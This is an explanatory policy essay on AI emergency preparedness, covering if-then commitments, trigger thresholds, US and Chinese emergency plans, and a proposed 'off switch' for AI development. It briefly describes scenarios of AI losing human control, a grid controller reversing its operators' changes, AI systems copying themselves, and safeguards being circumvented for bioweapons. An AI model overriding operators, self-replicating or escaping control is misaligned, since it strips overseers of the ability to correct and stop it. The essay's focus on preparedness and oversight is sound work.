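An advance commitment specifies which finding will trigger which action. Stock exchanges already use one when they stop trading after a 7% fall without first debating its cause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the idea's use in AI safety to "if-then commitments", which have the form "if a model has this dangerous ability, these protections must be in place". People can agree on the protections even if they disagree about when, or whether, the ability will arrive.

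A government could make similar commitments for each of the three scenarios. For example:

| If a test finds that | Then |
|---|---|
| Agents from many firms sell at once in a simulated crisis | The financial regulator limits how fast any agent may sell |
| A grid controller reverses changes made by its operators | The utility disconnects it from the switches |
| Beginners with a model complete far more laboratory tasks than those without | The developer may not release the weights of that model or similar ones |

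Deciding early helps because nobody yet knows which company the decision will affect, and nobody is panicking. But a badly chosen trigger could go off by chance. Suppose a trial has 76 people with AI and 76 without, and everyone has a 6% chance of success. Even though AI makes no difference, the AI group has roughly a one in five chance of getting at least twice as many successes as the other group. A government that used doubling as its trigger would need a much larger trial.

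People can also abandon a commitment when it becomes hard to keep. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight did not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A law would bind competitors too, although legislators could repeal it.

### Emergency plans

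A trigger is useful only if somebody has a plan for what to do next. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies. In the first, AI speeds up its own development until people lose control of it. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model. In the third, somebody gets around a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon.

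In the loss of control scenario, some employees of the AI company realise that the new system could threaten national security, but they don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also propose regular interviews with employees of AI companies, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. An emergency unit would forecast dangerous AI abilities and alert national security advisers, and regular drills would test the plans.

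Most of these measures would help with emergencies that start inside an AI company, but an inspector at OpenAI would not see a grid operator's badly designed controller or a terrorist's copy of an open model.

China already has a general emergency system with four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. Its February 2025 national plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and set protections for each level of danger, which would strengthen the first two phases. It also suggests that computing providers watch for AI systems copying themselves, and that companies investigate failures without assigning blame.

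China has also shown that a government can act before a disaster. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. A government cybersecurity team warned that the agent could misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The restrictions were limited, addressed an ordinary risk, and applied to users rather than developers.

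Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to prepare for a much larger response by building an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they chose to. They favour eventually using the switch. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of the current course, but they argue that even people who doubt this should want the ability to stop.

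The proposal would be difficult to carry out, as Barnett and Scher acknowledge. Countries would have to monitor the specialised chips used to train AI, including chips held by rivals they don't trust. Sceptics might also worry that governments would use such powers too readily. But if countries waited for a disaster before building the switch, they might not finish it in time to use it.
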